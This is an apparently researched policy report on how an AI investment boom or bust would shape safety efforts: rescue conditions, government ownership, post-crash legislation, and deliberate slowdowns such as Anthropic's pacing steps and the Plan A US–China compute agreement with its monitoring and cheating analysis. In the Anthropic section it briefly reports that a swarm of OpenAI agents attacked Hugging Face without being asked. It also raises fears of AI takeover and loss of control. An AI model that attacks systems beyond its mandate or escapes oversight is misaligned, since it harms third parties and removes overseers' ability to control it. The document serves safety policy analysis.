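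Incident reporting needs more careful design, because staff would have a strong reason not to report a serious incident if any such incident could stop the next payment. Governments should therefore penalize concealment and let a company keep its funding if it reports a problem promptly and deals with it.

Taking model weights as collateral for a loan would give the government a say in who receives them. But if the company defaulted, the government might end up with a dangerous model. It would then have to store the model securely and resist licensing it widely to recover its money.

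Reserved compute would cost least just after a bust, when many chips would be idle. The 5-gigawatt first phase of the Ohio campus could run about 3.6 million H100s, at the earlier assumption of 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its equipment. One per cent of them, roughly 36,000 chips, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under 90 days. Renting that many would cost about $860 million a year at $2.74 per chip per hour, but if the rent fell to $0.50 after a bust, the company would give up less than $160 million a year by reserving them.

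The government could also buy whole data centres. Ramzanali proposes turning those left without owners into a public cloud, which could build on an existing pilot programme that provides researchers with computing. National laboratories could buy the sites at bankruptcy auctions, though he warns that public bidders shouldn't push up the price. Safety researchers would benefit only if the programme gave them a share of the computing. Without rules on who could use the chips and for what, the cloud could be used to train more capable models as easily as to test existing ones.

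These conditions have two weaknesses that the bank rescues exposed. Companies can escape them by repaying early, so safety duties would have to continue for a fixed period or for as long as the company held the models. The conditions would also bind only the companies that took the money. Google would probably never need a rescue, and its models can be as dangerous as any other company's. A law that applied to every developer would be fairer and harder to escape, and Congress could pass one as part of a rescue.

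### The state as owner and regulator

Abdullahi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that even a 5% government stake in OpenAI would create regulatory conflicts. If a safety rule delayed a model and cut OpenAI's $840 billion valuation by a tenth, the public's shares would lose $4.2 billion in value.

But the US government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% stake would also entitle it to 5% of after-tax profits. This would raise its share of each extra dollar of profit from 21 to about 25 cents, so by this measure the conflict of interest would grow only a little. A 61% stake, like the one the Treasury held in General Motors, would raise the government's share to 69 cents.

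The comparison leaves out politics. Officials aren't held responsible for how much tax one company pays, but they could be blamed if the public's OpenAI shares fell, because newspapers would report their value every day. If the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would also gain financially from being stricter with Anthropic. Altman's proposal that all the leading companies contribute the same percentage would reduce this bias, but he can't make his rivals agree.

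Some evidence suggests that governments enforce rules less strictly against organizations they own. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned US power plants and water utilities broke environmental laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be punished. Most of the publicly owned facilities were wholly owned by public bodies, so the finding applies better to a nationalized AI developer than to one in which the government holds a 5% stake.

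The General Motors case is harder to interpret. In 2010, while the Treasury was the company's largest shareholder, the road safety regulator decided not to investigate airbag failures that turned out to come from a deadly fault in the ignition switch. But the regulator had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no shares in the company, so ownership can't be the whole explanation.

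The government could limit its conflict of interest by holding non-voting shares through a fund that has no contact with regulators. Its stake in Intel is close to this, since it has no board seat and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But a passive owner can't insist on safety. An owner with control could replace reckless managers or stop a training run, but those powers would be dangerous if the government wanted to use AI for surveillance or to stay in office.

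### Would a rescue keep the race going?

A bust would slow the growth of compute and might remove some competitors, but a rescue could undo both effects. In the earlier example with chips that last three years, installed compute grows about 1.7-fold in the two years after spending halves. If a rescue kept spending flat instead, it would grow about 2.7-fold. The difference equals almost seven months of growth at the boom's rate, so the rescue would cancel a useful part of the delay.

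A rescue's effect on competition depends on which company the government saves. In the five-team race described earlier, the risk of disaster fell from 70% to 30% when the second-placed team gave up. Rescuing that team would bring the risk back to 70%. But a rescue that prevented a monopoly could be worth some extra racing, since a monopolist would be harder to keep in check.

The reason officials gave for a rescue would also matter afterwards. If they told voters that the country had to save OpenAI to stay ahead of China, they would find it awkward a year later to ask OpenAI to slow down.

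Governments could avoid much of this by choosing what to pay for. Emergency loans to insurers and banks would contain a panic without buying any chips. Money to run a bankrupt developer could cover security, safety staff and service to existing customers, but exclude new hardware and larger training runs. Guarantees for new data centres, which Friar described in 2025, would do the most to keep the race going.

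## How would a crash change political support for AI safety rules?

A crash would probably make it easier to pass laws against AI companies in general, but harder to pass laws about the dangers of very advanced AI. Some people in AI policy fear this outcome, while others see it as the best chance to restrict the industry. After earlier crashes, the US Congress mostly regulated whatever it blamed for the losses. It might include safety rules in a similar law after an AI crash if somebody had already drafted them.

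### Why advocates could lose credibility

Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, argues that a crash could discredit people who warn about AI even if the technology kept improving. He expects events to unfold roughly like this:

1. Investors can't buy AI progress itself, so they buy chips, data centres and companies. Some of these bets exclude each other. For example, either a few countries will host most of the world's AI computing or many will build their own, but investors are paying for both.
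2. When one of these futures starts to look unlikely, the people who bet on it sell. Others who already thought AI looked like a bubble get nervous and sell too.
3. Politicians become less willing to help AI companies with permits and purchases, which pushes prices down further.
4. The public concludes that the AI bubble has burst. Development continues, because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of compute.
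5. Policymakers check what AI experts told them against their old notes and memos.

Most experts on advanced AI earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than others did, and they often cited the most impressive investment figures and test results. Leicht thinks proposals to address catastrophic risks would lose support after a crash because they depend on a belief in very fast progress. Government programmes to speed up AI would lose support too, and populist politicians would find it easier to dismiss the experts.

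Leicht advises the experts to do nothing and keep a low profile until the conversation picks up again. Experts who insist they predicted better models, not higher share prices, may be right, but they also remind everyone of their boldest claims. Leicht isn't sure any of this will happen, since investors might move their money to other AI companies.

Leicht saw an early sign of this when policymakers asked whether GPT-5 was a flop. A reader of his essay replied that GPT-5's capabilities were roughly on trend, and that most people would hardly notice when AI systems went from handling day-long tasks to two-day tasks. If that reader is right, experts could lose credibility even while progress is fast.

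Some members of the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the safety field's money and staff, worry that believers in imminent AGI would explain a crash away. One critic on the movement's online forum wrote that believers could claim they had been right about the technology but safety measures had held it back, or they could keep postponing the predicted date by a year. Others replied that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within a decade would justify the movement's work. The critic also found no sign that financial analysts were counting on AGI, which is another reason a crash might not show how far away AGI is.

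Safety advocates also depend less on forecasts than they did when Leicht wrote. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that losing control of AI has become a more pressing concern, and that even leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A fall in share prices does less harm to arguments about what current models do than to arguments based on forecasts.

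### Why weakened companies might face new rules

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 post, presents a crash as an opportunity for the AI industry's opponents to win restrictions before the industry recovers. AI companies would be short of money and their executives distracted, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste.

The author prefers this to waiting for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm people. Nobody knows when one will come, and by then the models might already be dangerously capable. Even after one, the industry might find money and political support for supposedly safer versions.

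But the post argues that AI safety advocates are badly prepared. Many have tried to influence companies and governments from the inside, assuming that models would rapidly become more useful. After a crash, people would ridicule their warnings about powerful AI. The post calls for a broader movement that can unite groups that often oppose each other and is willing to use civil disobedience.

One commenter doubted that a crash would weaken developers much, because they could cut training spending at short notice and rent cheaper compute. The author called this a solid point.

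Another commenter expected that people would keep using AI after a crash and that only investors, who are used to losing money on risky bets, would be outraged. The author answered that artists, privacy campaigners, families targeted by deepfakes, environmentalists and some Christians were already angry about AI. In *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (Hendrix, 2025), the technology journalist Brian Merchant likewise describes more anger at AI executives than he has seen in over 15 years of reporting.

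Events since then support the post's claims about public anger, but not its claims about the companies' finances. Those relied on OpenAI and Anthropic each losing more than $5 billion a year, and Anthropic now roughly breaks even.

The post and Leicht's essay both predict that a crash would discredit talk of catastrophic risk and strengthen populist opposition to AI. Leicht considers that opposition a threat to sensible policy, while the post argues for using it. They disagree mainly about whether the rules that angry voters want would also make advanced AI safer.

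### What governments did after earlier crashes

| Episode | Main response | What it covered | What it didn't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot-com crash, 2000–2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | Company accounts, auditors and executives' responsibility for the accounts | Limit how internet companies used personal data |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | Banks, derivatives and consumer loans | Break up the largest banks |
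| AI winters, 1970s and late 1980s | Funding cuts | Research budgets | Set rules for AI products |

It took accounting scandals as well as a fall in share prices to produce the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000, and Congress passed no major reform for more than two years. Then the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and on June 25, 2002 the telecom company WorldCom admitted to a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. President Bush signed the Act 35 days later. Congress could move that fast partly because a Senate committee had approved a bill the week before WorldCom's admission.

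The same anger did not help online privacy. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a privacy law, but in October 2001 its new chairman said he would focus on enforcing existing laws. Ramzanali cites Matthew Crain's history, in which the dot-com bubble sped up the growth of advertising based on tracking people. Ramzanali expects AI companies desperate for revenue after a crash to turn to similar methods, so a crash could make some harmful practices more common.

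The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Ramzanali says Congress put it together too quickly for much debate, and that the largest banks are now bigger than before the crisis. Restrictions won after a crash can also weaken once the industry recovers. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for automatically applying the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. That is one reason Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, was not on the list of systemically important institutions when it failed in 2023.

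But Dodd-Frank also shows that a law passed in response to a crash can include rules unrelated to the crash. It requires companies to disclose whether their products contain certain minerals from in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the mineral trade had financed armed groups. Senators had already introduced a separate bill on this in 2009. The Act's new consumer finance agency grew out of a proposal that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had published in 2007.

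AI safety rules could pass in the same way. Incident reporting would fit easily into a law about what companies must disclose. Protection for AI staff who report dangers would too, since Sarbanes-Oxley already protects employees of public companies who report fraud. A limit on model capabilities would be much harder to add.

The AI winters, periods when funders lost faith in the field, fit Leicht's forecast better. After a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, British funders cut support for AI at most universities, and a large national programme didn't follow until 1983. In the late 1980s the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, and the US military's research agency cut back its AI work. Researchers lost credibility for years, even though some of their ideas later succeeded. But few people used AI then, so this history is a poor guide to how legislators would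 treat an industry with over a billion customers.

Another reader of Leicht's essay suggested studying cryptocurrency, where US political support reversed. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, regulators sued several large crypto companies under existing laws, but Congress passed no major new restrictions. The industry then spent heavily on the 2024 election. By July 2025, 32 months after the collapse, it had won a new law it had lobbied for. The chance to pass AI safety rules after a crash might disappear as quickly.

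### The reforms already waiting

In Tech Policy Press' *What to do if the AI bubble bursts*, Ramzanali says people reacting to a crisis can't think about big ideas, so he wants the debate to happen now. His programme covers financial engineering, fraud, public computing, research, workers, separating AI developers from cloud companies, utility-style regulation and surveillance-based business models. None of these headings is about dangerous capabilities, but two details could still help safety regulators. He wants cloud companies to check who their customers are, and he proposes a new digital regulator, which Congress could later give safety duties.

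The Open Markets Institute also has a post-crash programme, which focuses on preventing bailouts. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Hendrix that reformers were not well placed to act after a crash, and she mainly wanted stronger competition law, especially for cloud companies. If Congress needed ideas quickly and turned to these groups, it would find little about testing models or securing their weights.

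Congress might also respond by focusing on China. Chatham House suggests that a crash could lead the United States to seek new export controls on advanced chips. Such controls would restrict Chinese developers without requiring American ones to be any safer.

### Public opinion and the industry's money

Most Americans already want something close to AI safety rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that much importance to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

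People rated each goal separately, so these answers don't show what they would give up for safety. After a crash with many layoffs, they might care much more about protecting workers than about controlling AI. 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, so neither has a clear advantage on the issue and both could gain by taking it up.

Politicians can also lose interest in AI safety rules without a crash. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", then lobbied against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. Government officials changed their tone as quickly.

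The AI industry has struggled to win votes with its campaign spending. AI super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

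Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million spent for and against him, and Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a clear defeat for safety rules.

By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

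A bust would probably hurt the political networks for and against strict AI rules, because both get money from people and companies whose wealth depends on AI. Supporters would face weaker opposition but would also lose campaign money. Google and Microsoft could still afford to lobby.

### Data centres and the overshoot coalition

An overshoot would bring more data centre construction, which is what voters have opposed most directly. In November 2026 they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, counts ten states with such votes, while Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen. Betz attributes the results to concerns about energy bills, land use and local control. In Ohio, one bipartisan group backed restrictions in ten cities and villages,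 and all ten passed. Georgia and Maine elected governors who want to pause construction, though Ruddock warns that statewide races rarely depend on a single issue.

*2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) argues that opposition to data centers can unite rural and urban voters from both parties. It already has some support from both parties in Congress. Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for a national moratorium after his party's losses, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have their own moratorium bill.

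These people don't necessarily want safer models. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed the GRID Act, which would make data centres supply their own power so that households don't pay for it. Supplying its own power wouldn't stop a data centre from training a dangerous model, but the bill would also make operators disclose their current and future utility use, which could help regulators find large training sites.

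The moratorium bill offers more room for safety rules. The Rachel Carson Council's *Action Alert* describes it as a pause until Congress puts "real protections" in place, though the appeal is about power grids, utility bills, water and fossil fuels. Safety advocates could try to have model testing and audits included in those protections. The coalition might agree in exchange for help with its own demands.

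A bust could break up this coalition by cancelling the projects that brought it together. Some anger would remain if households were still paying for power plants and transmission lines built for data centres that never opened.

### Evidence that would favour each forecast

| What to watch after a crash | Would favour Leicht | Would favour an open window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polls | Far fewer people say AI is developing too fast | Support for human control stays near 80% |
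| Congressional hearings | Members ask experts about failed predictions | Members ask companies about their models' behaviour |
| Bills | They cover only fraud, debt and jobs | They include audits, incident reports or limits on training |
| Data-centre opponents | They disband when projects stop | They stay organized and take up other AI rules |

Small changes in the polls wouldn't mean much. The September poll had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so two such polls could differ by about four points by chance. A fall from 64% to 60% would be weak evidence of a real change in opinion, but a fall to 50% would be much stronger evidence.

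An AI accident soon after a crash would make it harder to tell how the crash itself affected political support for safety rules. Congress might pass safety rules quickly after the accident, as it passed accounting rules after WorldCom, but the same accident might have led to the same rules during a boom.

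## How would spending affect attempts to slow AI on purpose?

An overshoot would make a deliberate slowdown more urgent but harder to carry out. Developers and governments would have more chips they could use to break an agreement, and developers would have larger bills to pay during the slowdown. A shortfall would ease both problems. A bust would mean fewer new chips, but it could bankrupt some of the companies that had promised to slow down.

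### What Anthropic has proposed and done

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

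Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He believes that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its promises.
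2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI-driven AI research and the growth of capabilities. The main new idea was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

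Anthropic also took steps on its own, which Parekh (2026) lists in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. It postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and is moving over 100 more technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better protection against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and none of them limits how many chips Anthropic buys.

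### How others responded

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the September proposal within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and officials in Washington called it a hoax.

A company can support a slowdown in principle while giving up very little. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing for its share sale that the company will go beyond embedded evaluators only if the whole industry does. He also found that Anthropic puts AI-driven AI research at the centre of its business plan in the filing, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors are therefore funding the research that Amodei wants to slow.

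Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the industry would be regulating itself. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Evaluators at an AI company would either depend on the company's investors for their pay, or earn far less than the people they were checking and eventually apply for jobs there.

Others think the delays are much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models will take AI beyond human control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days in total, and the proposed legal waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter than these figures because developers could keep making progress with their older models during the waits.

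How long companies can pause depends on their lead. Alexander (*Against SURA*, 2026) argues against stopping unilaterally. If governments can't agree on a global pause, he wants the leading safety-minded developers to pause together for as long as they stay ahead of everyone else, and to spend that time on alignment research. Amodei says the US lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A bust that hit American developers harder than Chinese ones would shorten that lead.

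### Plan A and its growing stock of chips

Plan A would last far longer than any company's lead. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

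Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the agreement would work between governments that don't trust each other. The governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move those to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies would keep training better models up to a ceiling, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

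The plan keeps compute growing throughout because inspectors can guard chips more easily than algorithms, which leak. Extra compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable words, even if models that reason in unreadable numbers would need fewer chips.

The drawback is that a breakdown of the agreement would be much more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (runaway improvement by AI systems) about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

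The starting assumption is that compute grows fivefold a year until 2033, which would require an overshoot relative to recent trends. If compute instead grew 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, the same explosion would take about a month in 2033. If spending stayed flat for so long that compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, it would take about six months. Slower chip purchases would therefore give governments much more time to respond to a broken agreement.

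Plan A proposes to address this danger through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres too, and eventually most of its factories. The more money countries and companies had invested in those sites, the harder it would be to decide to attack.

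Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could easily allow more chips later, but few would agree to destroy chips they already had. The main drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects and that models improved this way may be harder to understand. A bust would slow chip purchases much as Forethought suggests, but nothing would limit how fast software improved.

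### How compute growth shortens an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long two countries would keep an agreement to pause if either could cheat. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other and advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first provides 81% of the lagging country's progress.

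If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. It has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, so it needs 12 months to catch up even though it started only six months behind.

But both countries continue to add chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so that speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later has the same gap to close, but closes it faster:

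| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Months needed to catch up |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. Gan works out how much monitoring this takes and whether the countries would pay for it:

1. A country gets 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. When a government discovers cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get 1.0.
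2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.
3. If monitoring discovers cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). This reaches 32% when m × w = 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m points. The agreement is worth only 1.5 points more than racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556.
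5. The countries therefore need at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months in which to discover cheating.

By month 18.9 of the pause, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

If both countries also did the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement would become safer and therefore more valuable, and they could sustain it until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause would remain that a country that cheated couldn't catch up before the pause ended. Doubling the cost would prevent an agreement from starting.

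These dates are illustrative. Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he chose the points and the monitoring cost himself. Other reasonable choices change the answer a lot. In his own simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% after a 36-month joint pause. With those risks instead of the ones he chose, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone.

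He also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in his simulation the leader still reaches the final milestone first. The 32% figure is only the point at which cheating stops being worthwhile on average. A government that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, which many people would find unacceptable. The dates are less reliable than the basic mechanism, which is that cheating takes less time the later it starts, as long as capabilities are frozen and chips accumulate.

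### What faster or slower compute growth would do

Gan finds that if compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last workable date in the main example moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. An overshoot would also move the date earlier, but doubling every three months means 16-fold growth a year, far beyond any recent trend.

His formula for two equally capable countries makes it easy to try slower growth as well. It assumes that a cheat wins by gaining a lead of 12 months' progress at full speed:

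last workable month = (1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) ÷ (e^(6.89γ) − 1)]

Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, which is half the growth rate of compute. Only γ varies in the table, while the 12-month lead, the points and the monitoring cost stay the same.

| Growth in compute | Doubling time | Last workable month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-fold a year | 3 months | 7.8 |
| 4-fold a year (Gan's assumption) | 6 months | 12.4 |
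| 3.3-fold a year (trend since 2022) | 7 months | 13.9 |
| 2-fold a year | 12 months | 21.9 |
| 1.4-fold a year (long period of flat spending) | 25 months | 42 |
| 1.26-fold a year | 36 months | 60 |

Gan's assumption is close to the recent trend that Emberson describes in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Plan A's designers expect compute to grow between 1.26-fold and 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040. By this formula, their five-year pause at the level of top experts would last its full length only at the very bottom of that range, unless the countries found cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

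Chips bought before the pause matter too. If the follower in Gan's main example started with twice as many chips and the same capability gap, its initial catch-up time would be 10.25 months instead of 12, and the last workable date would come six months earlier, at month 12.9 instead of month 18.9. With half as many chips, the date would move to month 24.9. A spending shortfall that began years before any negotiations could therefore still help them succeed.

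A slowdown in only one country could have the opposite effect. In the main example, the follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. In another case, Gan raises the follower's research speed to 27% and reduces copying so that the follower still starts at the same speed. The agreement then lasts only until month 8.0. Foreign rivals could narrow the gap in compute this way if an American bust let them buy large numbers of cheap chips.

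At the start of a pause, restricting the follower's chips would help less than better security against stolen or leaked methods. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months, while halving the rate of copying lengthens it to 14.9 months.

Gan treats investment in chips as fixed in advance. In practice, a credible pause might persuade investors that better models were years away, and developers would then order fewer chips. If existing models were profitable enough, though, companies would keep buying chips to serve more customers.

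### How debts and contracts raise the price of slowing down

Companies can normally cut their costs by doing less research, but AI developers often can't because they have signed long compute contracts, as Anthropic has. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has still continued to sign large agreements. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, describes its $10 billion deal with Volta Infra, a start-up that was seven months old.

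Suppose a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue, expects better models to double it within a year, and has committed to spending $80 billion that year. If all goes to plan, its revenue reaches $100 billion and it has $20 billion left over. If a slowdown delays this growth by six months, revenue reaches only about $71 billion and the company is about $9 billion short. If it had committed to spending only $50 billion, it would still have about $21 billion left after the same delay.

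Under an industry-wide agreement to slow down, no developer would lose customers to a rival that refused, but developers would still have to pay lenders and chip suppliers on the original dates. An overshoot financed by debt would therefore make developers more reluctant to slow down at the same time as faster progress made slowing down more important.

Developers could reduce the cost of slowing down by using research chips to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical accounts, a company that slows down on purpose cuts capabilities research from about two thirds of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. If the company spent $40 billion a year on compute, the cut would free about $19 billion of that.

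Customers would probably pay at least that much for it while chips are as scarce as they are in late 2026, but they might not after a bust. If the company had agreed to pay $2.74 per chip-hour and the market price had fallen to $0.50, it would recover only about $3.4 billion. It would also have to be careful about who rented the chips, since a rival that refused to slow down could use them to pull ahead.

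Investors haven't punished Anthropic for its first steps. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. But the essay announced a delay of only about six weeks, so the rise is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a year's delay. Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough about AI to postpone selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, six weeks after the first essay.

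A bust would make it easier to slow down in some ways. Rivals would have less money to overtake a cautious company, and a better model might bring in fewer new customers. But a company close to bankruptcy might abandon its waiting periods to release a product sooner. If the company failed, its promises might lapse, and the surviving hyperscalers might never have agreed to slow down.

### How a financial slowdown differs from a deliberate one

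A bust could delay AI by more than anything Anthropic has promised. In the earlier example where spending halves, installed compute gains only about seven months' worth of boom-time growth in two years. That is a delay of about 17 months in compute, though not necessarily in capabilities, and it falls within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. But the time would come in a very different form:

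| | Shortfall or bust | Anthropic's voluntary steps | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who slows | Companies that run short of money, power or chips | Anthropic | All licensed developers, under US and Chinese supervision |
| What slows | Chip purchases, and often safety research too | Some capability research and releases | Capabilities, while compute and safety research grow |
| For how long | Unpredictable | 14 days per frontier model, and at least six weeks before the next pretraining run | Until about 2040, or longer |
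| When progress resumes | When money or supplies return | Mostly on dates that the company chooses | When both governments consider it safe, or the agreement fails |
| Chips at the restart | Fewer than if the boom had continued | About the same | Many more than at the start |

Investment could return and end a financial slowdown while alignment researchers were still working on a serious problem. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar weakness because it ends on schedule whatever researchers have found, though the company can extend the delay to its next model. Amodei's proposed law would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause under Plan A can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, though by Gan's reasoning it would become harder to maintain each year.

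How a delay is used may matter more than its length. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* estimates the chance of a great future at 95% with ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown that limits everyone's compute, even for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses about a plan he helped write. A bust would be closest to the crude slowdown, but probably much shorter.

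The same author thinks even a crude slowdown is usually better than nothing, though one that comes too early can use up political support for a pause. He also cites a colleague's estimate that an international agreement has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. Governments can't cheat on a bust as they can on an agreement, but well-funded companies and countries can keep building through one without having to explain themselves to anyone.

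## How should safety planners act before they know which path spending takes?

Planners should start with work that helps on every spending path, then split much of their remaining effort between preparing for a bust and for an overshoot. Nobody can forecast AI spending well enough to justify planning for only one outcome. Planners should also have some projects ready to launch once the path becomes clearer.

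### What each planner could do

The table sorts possible actions for a regulator, a research group and a foundation that funds safety work. Verification here means building tools to check whether developers and governments follow safety rules and agreements.

| Planner | Useful on every path | Pays mainly on one path | Prepare now, start later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety funder | Cash reserves for the groups it supports | Bust: a fund to buy cheap compute. Overshoot: large, fast grants for verification | Draft rental contracts, and a list of researchers to approach after layoffs |
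| Research group | Methods that work on many kinds of model | Bust: large experiments on rented chips. Overshoot: ways to oversee much faster AI research | Complete experiment plans that need only compute |
| Regulator | Rules for reporting incidents and large training runs | Bust: a register of resold chips. Overshoot: automated checks on many more sites | Safety conditions for a rescue, and a procedure for approving buyers of model weights |

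A foundation can move money within weeks, while a research group may need months to hire people. Regulators are usually slowest, so they gain most from drafting rules before they need them.

### A worked example

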